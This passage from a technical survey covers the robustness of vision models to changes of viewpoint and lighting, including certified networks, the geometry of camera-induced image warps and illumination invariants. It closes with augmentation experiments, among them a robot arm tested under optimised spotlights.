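The main objection to these certificates is that each covers only the family of transformations it models. A proof for rotations of up to 30 degrees does not cover a 20-degree rotation combined with a slight blur, and a proof about a known room no longer applies if someone moves a chair or switches on a lamp.

Li and colleagues certified networks against combinations of blur, shift, brightness and contrast, then tested them on generated fog, snow, frost and similar damage that the proofs do not cover. On CIFAR-10 the certified network was right 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 for an ordinary network and 65.6 for AugMix, a leading training method for this kind of damage. On ImageNet it scored 21.9 per cent, between the ordinary network's 18.3 and AugMix's 25.7. They also found that accuracy fell little just outside the certified range,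 from 70.4 to 70.0 per cent when the brightness change grew from 40 to 50 per cent.

These results show that certified networks need not be brittle to transformations outside the family their certificates cover. It is unclear whether the certificates predict this robustness, because the networks were also trained on noisy and transformed pictures, which could produce the same benefit without any proof. The fog and snow were computer-generated, so the results may not hold in real weather.

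Durand and colleagues accept the objection and enlarge the family. They argue that pixel noise and affine maps cover only a small part of what happens when a camera forms an image, and that proofs must also cover perspective. Others are extending the proofs to systems that act. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) lets several transformations affect different objects in the same image, and *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds a camera-guided robot's actions rather than an image's label. Each extension brings the family closer to physical change but makes the proof harder, as the tiny movements in the verification contest illustrate. Fischer and colleagues warn regulators in particular to understand exactly which property a certificate establishes, so that they do not approve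 a system for safety-critical use because they misread its certificate.

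## How a change of viewpoint changes an image

The proofs about a camera moving through a room needed a three-dimensional model of the room, whereas rotations, affine maps and smooth deformations of a photograph use no information about distance. A formula for how a camera movement changes an image shows when these transformations can still reproduce that change.

### The warp caused by a moving camera

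Put a pinhole camera at the origin of space, looking along the third axis, and measure image positions in units of the focal length, the distance from the pinhole to the image plane. A point of the scene at $X = (X_1, X_2, X_3)$ has depth $X_3$ and appears in the picture at

$$\pi(X) = \left(\frac{X_1}{X_3},\; \frac{X_2}{X_3}\right).$$

If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, an image coordinate of 0.1 lies 100 pixels from the centre. Sundaramoorthi, Petersen and Soatto (2009), in *On the Set of Images Modulo Viewpoint and Contrast Changes*, derive the effect of a rigid camera movement, which takes three steps:

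1. Take an image point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ and write $\bar{x} = (x_1, x_2, 1)$, its homogeneous coordinates. If the surface visible there has depth $Z(x)$, the surface point lies at $\bar{x}Z(x)$ in space.
2. Move the camera. Relative to its new position, the scene has turned by a rotation $R$ and moved by a vector $T$, so the surface point lies at $R\bar{x}Z(x) + T$.
3. Project this point into the new picture.

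The result is the warp, the map that carries each point of the old picture to its place in the new one:

$$w(x) = \pi\big(R\bar{x}\,Z(x) + T\big).$$

The derivation assumes a rigid scene, constant light and Lambertian surfaces, which are ideally matt, so each surface point looks equally bright from every direction. The new image $J$ then satisfies $J(w(x)) = I(x)$. The equation fails for a highlight on a polished car, because the highlight moves across the bodywork as the viewer walks past.

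For a sideways movement, $R$ is the identity and $T = (t, 0, 0)$, so the warp is $w(x) = (x_1 + t/Z(x),\; x_2)$. If $t$ is 0.2 metres, a surface 2 metres away moves by 0.1, or 100 pixels, in the image, and one 4 metres away moves by 50 pixels. A forward movement of $a$ metres enlarges each surface by the factor $Z/(Z-a)$. Moving one metre forward doubles the size of an object 2 metres away but enlarges one 10 metres away by only 11 per cent, whereas a test that resizes the photograph enlarges both equally. A note in *Visual Representations* (2014) accordingly calls shifts and rescalings of the picture a "very crude approximation" of movement through space.

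### Movements that a generated family reproduces exactly

Projection ignores any common positive factor, so $\pi(cX) = \pi(X)$. If the camera turns without moving from its place, $T$ is zero and the depth cancels:

$$w(x) = \pi(R\bar{x}).$$

Both coordinates of $w$ are now ratios of linear expressions with a common denominator, so the warp is a homography. This holds for a scene of any shape. No surface disappears behind another, because the pinhole does not move. If the camera only rolls about its viewing direction, the denominator is 1 and the homography is an ordinary rotation of the image.

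Turning a camera sideways moves different parts of the image by different amounts. If the camera turns 10 degrees to the left, the point at the centre of the image moves right by 0.176 focal lengths, while a point 0.5 focal lengths to the right of the centre moves by 0.242, more than a third further.

Depth also cancels if the scene is flat. Suppose every visible point lies on the plane $n \cdot X = d$. Since $X = \bar{x}Z$, we have $1/Z = n\cdot\bar{x}/d$, and therefore

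$$R\bar{x}Z + T = Z\left(R + \frac{T n^{\mathsf T}}{d}\right)\bar{x}.$$

The factor $Z$ cancels on projection, which leaves a homography for any camera movement that keeps the plane in front of the camera.

| Camera movement | Scene | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls about its viewing direction | Any | Rotation |
| Turns on the spot | Any | Homography |
| Any | Flat | Homography |
| Moves sideways without turning | Flat wall facing the camera | Shift |
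| Moves forwards without turning | Flat wall facing the camera | Even enlargement |
| Changes place | Not flat | Depends on the depth of every point |

Tests with rotations and homographies therefore correspond to real events, such as a tilted phone or a road sign seen at an angle. Rotating a photograph turns everything in it, including the table, the horizon and the shadows, as tilting the camera would. If a mug falls over in front of a fixed camera, only the mug turns. The upright background could help a model recognise the fallen mug or make recognition harder, and a test that rotates the whole photograph measures neither effect.

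An affine map is a good approximation when the differences in depth across an object are small compared with its distance from the camera. For example, if a book cover 20 centimetres wide faces the camera and then turns by 30 degrees about its vertical midline, one edge moves 5 centimetres nearer and the other 5 centimetres farther away. At a distance of 2 metres, the near edge looks 5 per cent taller than the far one, so an affine map, which keeps them equal, is nearly right. At 40 centimetres, the difference is 29 per cent.

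Any smooth warp is close to affine over a small enough patch of the image. In *Viewpoint Induced Deformation Statistics and the Design of Viewpoint Invariant Features*, Vedaldi and Soatto acknowledge that such simple maps could capture most of the deformations caused by a change of viewpoint. But they found that the exceptions, which occur at sharp features of the surface and at edges where one object hides another, are rare but highly salient. Matching methods based on affine maps failed on scenes with these features.

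### Why the warps do not form a group

Two successive camera movements through a rigid scene are equivalent to a single movement, and their warps compose correctly as long as the second warp uses the depths seen from the intermediate position. An image does not contain these depths. If we allow every warp that some rigid scene could produce, we can therefore also compose warps that belong to different scenes. Sundaramoorthi and colleagues prove that the result may not be a warp of any rigid scene, so the set of warps is not a group.

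To see why, fix the movement and ask where a point $x$ can land. The vector $T \times R\bar{x}$ is perpendicular to both $T$ and $R\bar{x}$, and hence to $R\bar{x}Z + T$ for every value of $Z$. This gives the epipolar constraint,

$$\bar{w}(x) \cdot (T \times R\bar{x}) = 0,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is $w$ in homogeneous coordinates. Geometrically, each point can only slide along one line in the new picture, and its depth determines how far it goes. After a sideways movement, for example, every point stays on its own row. A rigid scene thus has one free number per image point, while a general displacement field has two.

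We can compose a warp from a sideways movement past one surface with a warp from an upward movement past an unrelated surface. The first moves each point to the right by a freely chosen amount, and the second moves it up by another. The epipolar constraint is linear in the nine entries of the matrix that sends $\bar{x}$ to $T \times R\bar{x}$. Nine pairs of matching points in general position satisfy it only if the matrix is zero, so with suitable surfaces the composition violates the constraint for every possible $R$ and $T$.

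The published proof instead shows, by writing out the composition, that the combined translation would have to vary from point to point unless the second depth map equals the depths that the first movement produces.

### The smallest group that contains them

In their second theorem, Sundaramoorthi and colleagues prove that the smallest group containing the warps is the set of all orientation-preserving diffeomorphisms of the plane, meaning those that do not mirror the picture. Their proof starts from the velocities of the picture's points, which are $(1/Z, 0)$ as a camera starts to move sideways and $(0, 1/Z)$ as it starts to move up or down. The depth map $Z$ can be any smooth positive function, so $1/Z$ can be too, and every smooth function is the difference of two smooth positive ones. Adding and subtracting these velocities therefore gives every smooth velocity field, and flows along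 such fields generate these diffeomorphisms.

The velocity formula in the printed proof has a plus sign where the quotient rule requires a minus. This error is harmless because the affected term is zero for sideways and vertical movements, which are enough for the argument. A more serious problem is that the proof adds velocities, while a group only allows maps to be composed. Composing many tiny movements approximates the flow of a sum of velocities, but the group need not contain the map being approximated.

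Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators*, supply most of the missing argument, although they were studying which functions certain neural networks can represent. Take a diffeomorphism that moves nothing outside some bounded region. They split it up as follows:

1. By a deep theorem of differential geometry, it is a composition of finitely many flows.
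2. Each flow is a composition of many short ones, which stretch and turn the plane so little that their displacement gradient stays below 1.
3. Each short flow is a composition of two maps, one that moves points only horizontally and one that moves them only vertically.

Each of these horizontal maps is a composition of two camera warps. If the map moves the point $x$ by $b(x)$, which may be negative, and $c$ is a constant larger than the greatest leftward movement, then $b + c$ is positive everywhere. A camera moving sideways by $t$ past a surface of depth $Z = t/(b+c)$ moves each point by $b + c$. The opposite movement in front of a flat wall then shifts the whole picture back by $c$. The same construction works for vertical maps. For diffeomorphisms that do not leave the surroundings in place, Teshima and colleagues show that one additional affine map is enough on any bounded frame. An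 affine map that does not mirror the picture also splits into horizontal and vertical maps, so the theorem holds for pictures of finite size.

This construction uses a new surface at almost every step. It is like photographing a scene, printing the photograph on a differently shaped surface, photographing that, and repeating the process many times. Soatto likewise notes that the depth function has to vary for the warps to generate every diffeomorphism. The group therefore contains the image changes that chains of unrelated scenes can produce, which is a much larger set than one object in front of one camera can produce.

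### Too large and too small

Diffeomorphisms include many changes that no rigid object makes, such as a face starting to smile. Another is a swirl that turns the middle of a picture by 40 degrees and leaves a wide border in place, which the epipolar constraint rules out. If the border stays still, the constraint forces all other points to move along lines that are parallel or pass through one common point. The points of a swirl circle around its centre, so the lines joining their old and new positions are not all parallel and have no common point. A model that fails on swirls may therefore still handle every movement of a camera around a rigid object.

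The family is also too small, because a diffeomorphism is invertible and can neither hide a surface nor reveal one. Consider two points on the same row of a picture. The near one is at $x = 0.08$ with depth 2, and the far one is at $x = 0.10$ with depth 4. After a sideways movement of 0.2, their positions are

$$0.08 + \frac{0.2}{2} = 0.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10 + \frac{0.2}{4} = 0.15.$$

The near point was to the left of the far one and is now to its right. A continuous, invertible map that keeps every point on its row can reverse the order of two points only by mirroring the row, so no orientation-preserving diffeomorphism of this kind can produce the change.

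Suppose the near point is the right-hand edge of a post that extends from 0.06 to 0.08, in front of a wall at depth 4. The edge reaches the far point when the camera has moved 0.08, with both at 0.12, and the post then hides that point until the movement reaches 0.16. At the end, the post covers the part of the wall that was visible between 0.11 and 0.13 at the start, and the part it originally covered, between 0.06 and 0.08, has come into view. The first photograph does not show the colour of that newly visible strip, so a program that only rearranges the photograph's pixels would have to invent it.

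A smooth surface can hide part of itself in the same way. For a sideways movement, the warp stays invertible along a row only if $1 + t\,\frac{d}{dx}(1/Z)$ is positive everywhere, which is a form of the no-folding condition for displacement fields. If a smooth surface joined the two points above and $1/Z$ fell evenly from 0.5 to 0.25 between them, the slope of $1/Z$ would be −12.5, and the surface would start to hide part of itself at $t = 0.08$. At the edge of a separate object the depth jumps, so any sideways movement hides or reveals something.

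Cohen and Welling (2014) note in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* that an arbitrarily small movement in space can bring an arbitrarily bright object into view, such as a lamp behind a door frame. So although Mallat's scattering features change little under small smooth deformations, there is no such limit on how much they change under small movements in space. Soatto points out that rotation in the image plane causes no occlusion, but changing the camera's position does unless the scene is flat and faces the camera or is concave, like the inside of an empty bowl.

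### Movements act on scenes, not on images

The movements themselves form a group. Cohen and Welling describe a scene as a function that gives the colour and material at each point in space, and a movement transforms this function by the same rule that a shift or rotation applies to an image. The group laws hold exactly for the scene, and the difficulty arises when a camera projects it onto a picture.

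A change of viewpoint does not act on images, because the old picture and the camera movement do not determine the new picture. For example, a mug and a life-size photograph of it can be placed so that they look identical from one position. If the camera then moves to the side, the real handle may disappear behind the mug, but the printed handle stays visible. As Cohen and Welling note, the classical remedy was to assume a flat scene, for which homographies do act on the picture, but real scenes are not flat.

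Some current theory still uses the simpler model. *Visual Language Hypothesis* (2025) combines camera rotation, lighting, occlusion and changes of background in one group acting on images, and defines two images as equivalent in meaning if they lie on the same orbit. The mug is a counterexample to the geometric part of this definition. Occlusion cannot belong to such a group either, because it has no inverse.

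Network designers have found ways around the problem. Of all rotations in space, only those in the image plane have a known effect on a picture. The network in *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* (Howell, Klee and colleagues, 2023) therefore has a first stage that is equivariant to these rotations and maps the picture's features onto a sphere. Later stages are equivariant to all rotations in space, because all of them act on a sphere. When published, the network gave the best results on two standard datasets for estimating the orientation of objects. Cohen and Welling instead represent each object by a hidden list of numbers that rotations transform exactly, and train a network to draw the picture from the rotated list.

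Knowledge about a class of objects can also substitute for depth information. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013), any stored images can be used to build invariance to rotation in the image plane, but invariance to a face turning sideways requires stored images of other faces turning and is only approximate.

### What stays the same from every viewpoint

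Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993), in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*, proved that no quantity that can be computed from any picture of points in space stays the same whenever the viewpoint changes, however many points there are. Their result covers true perspective and two simpler models of projection. If such a quantity existed, a recognition program could rely on it and would not need tests with moving cameras.

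Moses and Ullman, in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, give a proof for orthographic projection, which drops the depth coordinate and approximates a distant view. An invariant quantity must have the same value for two objects that look the same from some direction. To show that it has the same value for all objects with a given number of points, it therefore suffices to link any two of them by a chain in which neighbours share a view.

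1. Replace the depths of $A$'s points with those of $B$. The front view does not change.
2. Replace the heights. The view from above does not change.
3. Replace the horizontal positions. The side view does not change, and the object is now $B$.

The quantity therefore has the same value for every object and is useless for recognition. Moses and Ullman show that it must still be the same for every object even if it may be wrong from some viewing directions, as long as the bad directions for an object and its close neighbours together make up less than about 14 per cent of all directions. Restricting the objects to those that resemble a prototype, such as a typical face, does not make the quantity useful either.

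Symmetry does help, because the ratio of the distances between two pairs of mirror-image points is invariant for all mirror-symmetric objects. Suppose the outer corners of someone's eyes are 90 millimetres apart and the corners of the mouth 50. When the head turns sideways by 60 degrees, a distant camera records both distances at half their size, so their ratio is still 1.8. Moses and Ullman prove that an invariant can distinguish two mirror-symmetric objects only by such ratios.

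Vedaldi and Soatto (2004), in *Features for Recognition*, call the general result misleading, because it concerns points without colour or brightness. They prove that useful invariants do exist for a matt surface of any shape, under even light and without occlusion. A change of viewpoint then warps the image by a continuous and invertible map, so any image property that all such maps leave unchanged is also unaffected by the viewpoint. Sundaramoorthi and colleagues add that later writers misread the result about points as one about images. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Moses and Ullman do treat brightness and again find only constant invariants, but for objects made of separate small patches and under lighting that may also change.

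The invariants of Vedaldi and Soatto cannot distinguish shapes. Any picture could show either a flat print or a curved object, as with the mug. An invariant has one value for all views of the print and one for all views of the object, and these values must be equal because the two share a view. Only the surface pattern is left to tell objects apart. In the published version, Vedaldi and Soatto (2005) note that shape helps again if a program works out the viewpoint while comparing two pictures, instead of removing the effect of viewpoint from each picture beforehand.

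Sundaramoorthi and colleagues construct the most informative invariant possible for smooth regions of an image under diffeomorphisms and contrast changes. With brightness as the height of a landscape, shrinking each closed contour line to a point produces a tree. Its ends are the peaks and pits of brightness, its forks are the passes where contours merge, and each end and fork is labeled with its brightness. A diffeomorphism moves the contours but keeps their nesting, and a contrast change alters the labels but keeps their order. Conversely, if two regions have matching trees with labels in the same order, some diffeomorphism and contrast change turn one into the other.

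For example, suppose an image has two bright spots with brightness 0.9 and 0.6 on a black surround, with a pass of 0.3 between them. Its tree has four vertices, with the pass joined to the two spots and the surround. The tree is the same whether the spots are round or star-shaped, close together or far apart. A smooth, bright C-shaped blob has the same tree as an I-shaped one if each has a single brightest point.

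The tree does not distinguish a picture from its mirror image either. *Morse Functions of the Two Sphere* (Nicolaescu, 2006) classifies smooth functions on a sphere by the same kind of labelled tree, and allows only deformations that preserve orientation, so a smooth region can always deform into its own mirror image without any reflection. For example, two spots side by side can do so by circling each other through a half-turn.

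The construction requires that brightness vary smoothly and that no two peaks, pits or passes be equally bright, so it applies to a patch of shaded skin but not across the outline of a face. A ridge of constant brightness, such as a pen stroke, has no single peak. Sundaramoorthi and colleagues suggest changing its brightness slightly to create one, but concede that the tree then treats a stroke of any shape as a thin blob.

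Soatto later added that such invariants keep all the relevant information only at infinite resolution, which no digital picture has. A pixel averages the light over a small area, and this averaging commutes only with shifts, rotations and reflections. If a camera moves back from a printed page until neighbouring letters merge into grey, the picture loses the peaks and pits that made up the tree, and enlarging it does not restore them.

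## How a change of lighting changes an image

The formulas for a moving camera assumed constant light. Lighting tests keep the camera and the objects still and change only the brightness and colour of the pixels. Testers usually apply one formula to the whole picture, although a moving lamp brightens some surfaces and darkens others, depending on which way they face. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) nevertheless expresses the common view that altering brightness, contrast and colour simulates the variability of real lighting.

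### The generated families

The table lists the usual families, for a pixel of brightness $v$ between 0 and 1.

| Change | New value | Free parameters | What stays unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | $v + b$ | 1 | Differences between pixels |
| Gain | $av$ | 1 | Ratios between pixels |
| Gamma | $v^\gamma$ | 1 | Ratios between the logarithms of pixels |
| Colour gain | Red, green and blue each times its own factor | 3 | Ratios within each colour |
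| Any contrast change | $k(v)$, with $k$ increasing | Unlimited | Order of brightness, shapes of the level curves |

Each family is a group if we ignore clipping at 0 and 1. Contrast changes also preserve the direction of the gradient, the arrow at each point of the image that points in the direction in which the image brightens fastest. By the chain rule, $\nabla k(I) = k'(I)\,\nabla I$, and multiplying the arrow by the positive number $k'(I)$ changes only its length.

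Colour gain preserves the order of brightness within each colour channel, but it can reverse the order in a grey-scale version. For example, a reddish patch with red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an average of 0.33, and a bluish patch with values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 has an average of 0.37. With a red gain of 1.5, the averages become 0.43 and 0.40, so the reddish patch is now the brighter one.

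These formulas correspond to some real changes. Turning up a distant lamp that shines on a flat matt poster brightens every pixel by the same factor, which is a gain. Changing the lamp's colour produces a colour gain if each of the camera's colour channels responds to a narrow band of wavelengths. Gamma resembles the processing inside a camera.

Testers often apply several changes in sequence. *OVSegDT* (2025), a paper on steering a robot towards a named object, multiplies brightness and contrast by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. It also alters saturation and hue, applies a gamma between 0.6 and 1.4, and adds artificial shadows, which are not contrast changes.

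### A matt surface under a moving lamp

For a matt surface and one distant lamp, the standard model is

$$I = \rho\,\max(n \cdot s,\, 0).$$

Here $\rho$ is the surface's colour, the fraction of light it reflects. The vector $n$ has length 1 and points straight out of the surface, and $s$ points towards the lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's strength. The product $n \cdot s$ is the lamp's strength times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a surface tilted 60 degrees away from the lamp receives half the light it would receive if it faced the lamp directly. A surface that faces away from the lamp has a negative product, which the maximum replaces with 0.

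Suppose a camera looks straight down on a white roof whose left and right sides each slope at 45 degrees. A lamp of strength 1 shines squarely on the left side and only grazes the right.

| Lamp | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| On the left | 1 | 0 |
| On the right | 0 | 1 |
| Overhead | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A contrast change that turned the first picture into the second would need $k(1) = 0$ and $k(0) = 1$, which no increasing function satisfies. The two sides have the same brightness in the overhead picture, so no function of brightness, increasing or not, can give one side the value 1 and the other 0.

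Contrast changes can also produce images that no lamp could produce. If a flat poster has patches of brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, a distant lamp always leaves them in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, whatever its position. A gamma of 2 changes the ratio to 1 to 4 to 16. So the generated family leaves out some images that relighting can produce and includes others that it can't, as diffeomorphisms do for changes of viewpoint.

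### Cast shadows, highlights and reflected light

The model leaves out three effects that are common in photographs.

A cast shadow appears where one object blocks light from reaching another. On a blank wall, the shadow's edge adds a new line to the image, which a contrast change cannot do because pixels that had equal values before the change still have equal values after it. The shadow's shape depends on the blocking object, which may be outside the picture.

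A highlight, the mirror-like reflection of a lamp on a shiny surface, moves when the lamp does. A strong highlight saturates the pixels it covers, so the surface's pattern is lost there.

Surfaces also light one another, as when a red wall tints a white shirt beside it. The effect depends on the shapes, colours and positions of both surfaces, so a pixel's brightness no longer depends only on the patch of surface it shows.

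### Why no perfect lighting invariant exists

Even without these effects, one photograph does not determine how the scene would look under another lamp. Jacobs, Belhumeur and Basri (1998), in *Comparing images under variable illumination*, showed that any two images could come from the same matt object under two different lighting conditions. Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, in *In Search of Illumination Invariants* (2000), proved that this holds even when the lamps' directions are fixed in advance. For any two smooth pictures $I$ and $J$ with no completely black pixels, say a cat and a teapot, and two distant lamps $s$ and $l$, there is a smooth matt surface that looks like $I$ under $s$ and like $J$ under $l$. The only condition on the lamps is that $s + l$ must not point straight along the camera's line of sight.

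The proof constructs the surface as a height $f(x, y)$ above the image plane:

1. Write the model for both pictures, $I = \rho\, s\cdot n$ and $J = \rho\, l \cdot n$. At each pixel the unknowns are the colour and the direction of the surface.
2. Multiply the first equation by $l \cdot n$ and the second by $s \cdot n$. The right-hand sides are then equal, so the colour drops out and leaves $(I\,l - J\,s)\cdot n = 0$.
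3. The direction $n$ is proportional to $(-\partial f/\partial x,\, -\partial f/\partial y,\, 1)$, so this is an equation for the slopes of $f$.
4. The vector $I\,l - J\,s$ is perpendicular to $n$, so it lies along the surface. Following it from point to point traces a curve on the surface. These curves cover the whole picture without crossing, and the height at which each one starts is a free choice.
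5. Choose starting heights that vary smoothly and leave no part of the surface in shadow.
6. Calculate the colour from $\rho = I/(s\cdot n)$. If it exceeds 1 anywhere, use stronger lamps.

The simplest case has one lamp at the right, $s = (1,0,0)$, and one beside the camera, $l = (0,0,1)$. The equation becomes $\partial f/\partial x = -I/J$, so each row of the picture can be solved separately. (The printed example has the sign wrong.) Where $I$ is 0.9 and $J$ is 0.3, the surface falls three units for every unit to the right. If it does not also slope up or down the picture there, its colour is $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2}$, or 0.95. Since $I$ and $J$ are positive, the surface falls all the way from left to right, so no part of it blocks the lamp at the right.

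An illumination invariant is a quantity computed from a picture that stays the same whenever the lighting of a matt object changes. By the theorem, any two pictures could show the same object under different lighting, so an invariant must have the same value for every picture. Chen and colleagues use this argument to extend Moses and Ullman's result from separate patches to connected surfaces. Their result also holds when light reflects between surfaces, provided the invariant is continuous. Making the surface very dark and the lamps very strong keeps the pictures the same but makes light that bounces twice negligible, because it loses most of its strength at each bounce.

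A classifier that ignored lighting perfectly on every conceivable matt object would thus give every picture the same label. This problem resembles the one with 6 and 9 and has the same solution. A surface that looks like a cat under one lamp and a teapot under another would be a carefully painted relief, which is rare, so a classifier can nearly always be right by relying on which objects are common.

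### The gradient direction changes less than brightness

No useful measurement is exactly invariant to lighting, but some vary less than others. Chen and colleagues calculated how the image gradient of a matt surface depends on the lamp. On a flat surface with a painted pattern, the gradient always points in the direction in which the paint brightens fastest. On a plain curved surface, each component of the gradient is the curvature in that direction times the lamp's component in the same direction.

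Suppose a plain surface bends four times as sharply across the picture as up and down it, like a slightly barrel-shaped mug. With the lamp to the upper right at 45 degrees, the brightness gradient is proportional to $(4, 1)$ and points 14 degrees above the horizontal. If the lamp moves 90 degrees to the lower right, the gradient turns by only 28 degrees. On a ball, which bends equally in all directions, it would turn by 90 degrees. On any plain surface, the gradient reverses if the lamp moves to the opposite side.

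Chen and colleagues tested how often the gradient direction stays the same by photographing 20 objects, including cups, plants and folded cloth, under 64 flashes on a dome. In these 1,280 pictures, the gradients at the same pixel under two different flashes most often pointed the same way. The team then used gradient direction to recognise 10 people from one frontally lit photograph each. The methods they compared it with were trained on several nearly frontally lit photographs. The table gives the percentage of errors by the angle between the lamp and the camera's line of sight.

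| Method | Up to 25° | 25–50° | 50–77° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of pixel values | 0 | 11.7 | 65.0 |
| Weighted sums of training pictures | 0 | 1.7 | 12.9 |
| Gradient direction | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Illumination cone with cast shadows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual normalised form of correlation is unaffected by brightness shifts and gains, which is exactly the invariance that the simplest lighting tests measure. In a test on the faces of 10 people, it made no errors while the lamp was near the camera but failed on most faces once the lamp was far to the side. With so few people, the differences between the better methods could look quite different on a larger collection.

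### All the images of one object

The last row of the table uses knowledge of how each face responds to light. This is possible because a photograph taken with two lamps on is the sum of the photographs taken with each lamp alone, as long as the camera records light linearly.

Shashua, in *Illumination and View Position in 3D Visual Recognition*, showed that three photographs are enough for a matt object without shadows. The brightness of a pixel is then $\rho\, n\cdot s$, which is linear in $s$. Any lamp vector is a weighted sum of three others that do not lie in one plane, $s = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + a_3 s_3$, so the new picture is the same weighted sum of the three known ones:

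$$I = a_1 I_1 + a_2 I_2 + a_3 I_3.$$

Three pixels of the new picture give three equations for the weights. The program then checks whether the picture shows the same object by comparing all the other pixels with their predicted values. It doesn't need to know the object's shape or the lamp's position. The prediction is only approximate where one of the three known pictures has a shadow, and it fails at highlights and inside cast shadows in the new picture.

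In *What Is the Set of Images of an Object under All Possible Illumination Conditions?*, Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998) included the surfaces that face away from the lamp. The vectors $\rho\, n$ of all pixels form the rows of a matrix $B$ with three columns. One lamp gives the picture $\max(Bs, 0)$, and several lamps give the sum of such pictures. Brightening all the lamps by the same factor multiplies the picture by that factor, and switching on two sets of lamps together adds their pictures, so the possible pictures form a convex cone, which they call the illumination cone.

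Lighting the white roof with a lamp of strength $a$ on the left and one of strength $b$ on the right gives the picture $(a, b)$, so the cone contains every pair of non-negative numbers. Starting from the picture $(1, 0.5)$, a gain can produce only pairs in the ratio 2 to 1, and a contrast change can produce only pairs in which the left side is brighter.

The argument about adding light holds for objects of any shape and material, including shiny ones. For convex matt objects, Belhumeur and Kriegman show that three photographs can determine the entire cone, although a rounded object may need up to five because a single lamp rarely reaches all of its visible surface. The cone's dimension is the number of different directions the visible surface faces. It is 1 for a flat poster, 3 for the corner of a box, and equal to the number of pixels for a ball.

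The cone of a ball nevertheless lies close to a subspace of few dimensions. Belhumeur and Kriegman measured how much the cones of a box corner and a tennis ball vary along each dimension. The variation dropped sharply after the third dimension for the box corner and more slowly for the tennis ball, though still by a factor of at least 100 within the first fifteen.

*Nine Points of Light*, a study of face recognition, credits Ronen Basri and David Jacobs with explaining this through spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The first nine are enough, and a short calculation shows why. Write $u = n\cdot s$ for a lamp of strength 1. The quadratic function closest to $\max(u, 0)$, averaged over all directions, is

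$$\max(u,0) \approx \frac{3}{32} + \frac{u}{2} + \frac{15}{32}u^2.$$

The brightness of a matte surface under a distant lamp is proportional to $\max(u,0)$, where $u = n \cdot s$, $n$ is the surface normal and $s$ is the direction to the lamp. The best quadratic approximation in $u$ captures 99.2 per cent of the squared size of this function. Its largest error is 0.09, for surfaces edge-on to the lamp, which should be black. Substituting $n \cdot s$ for $u$ gives one constant term, three terms in the components of $n$, and six terms in their products. The squares of the three components add up to 1, so one of the ten terms is redundant. Every picture of the object is therefore close to a weighted sum of nine fixed pictures, and only the weights depend on the lighting. Adding lamps changes only the weights. The calculation assumes a convex object, but according to *Nine Points of Light*, a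 low-dimensional approximation still works well for objects with cast shadows, with somewhat more dimensions.

Applying these results requires several photographs of the same object, or knowledge of its shape, whereas a typical robustness test starts from one labelled picture. Knowledge of similar objects can help. Belhumeur and Kriegman note that two objects with the same shape but different patterns, such as two brands of drinks can, have illumination cones that differ only by a fixed factor at each pixel. If we know how one can looks under a new lamp, we can multiply its image by these factors to get the image of the other can under that lamp.

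### Do brightness and colour changes stand in for relighting?

Miller and Tieu (2001), in *Color Eigenflows*, tested this by trying to turn one photograph of a scene into another. They first filmed a poster of printed colours in an office at different times of day and learned how colours typically change together. They fitted these learned changes to new pairs of photographs, alongside three simpler colour adjustments, including a separate gain for each colour. When only the camera's settings differed, the learned changes came closest for three of four pictures and second for the other. When the direction of the light and the shadows changed, none of the four methods worked with a single rule for the whole picture. Fitting a separate rule to each small patch left errors of 13.8 for the learned changes and 17.3 to 20.6 for the others, on a scale of 0 to 255. Separate rules for each patch can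 also partly match unrelated pictures, so this success is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment covers only a few scenes, but its result agrees with the roof example.

Recent studies test whether training on generated changes helps a model cope with real ones. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, rendered about 100,000 views in a virtual house, each under a default light and nine realistic lighting environments. They trained a ResNet-50 to group pictures by content and, in a separate part of its output, by lighting. Adding the lighting task raised accuracy on ImageNet from 20.2 to 21.7 per cent. They then replaced the rendered lighting with nine adjustments of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma, and tested on a smaller version of ImageNet. The gains were 0.4 points for the virtual house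 and 0.5 for ordinary photographs, both within the variation between runs.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that simple adjustments only partly approximate realistic lighting. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured how much a training signal improves ordinary recognition, and all the accuracies are low. On dark photographs, where better handling of light should matter most, even rendered lighting raised object recognition accuracy only from 28.7 to 28.9 per cent.

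Robots provide stronger evidence, because a robot that doesn't see properly fails at its task. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested SmolVLA, a model that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They ran three sets of simulated tasks, 500 attempts each, with shadows and reflections. In some runs they added a coloured spotlight, with settings either chosen at random or optimised to make the robot fail. One version of the model trained on the original pictures, and the other on pictures with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

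| Tasks | Training | No spotlight | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Original pictures | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | Random changes | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Object | Original pictures | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Object | Random changes | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Mixed, ten tasks | Original pictures | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| Mixed, ten tasks | Random changes | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 |

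Training with generated colour changes protected the robot almost completely from a light that cast shadows and lit the scene unevenly, even though no contrast change can reproduce those effects. The model could learn to ignore the features that a spotlight disturbs, so it did not need accurate copies of spotlit scenes in training.

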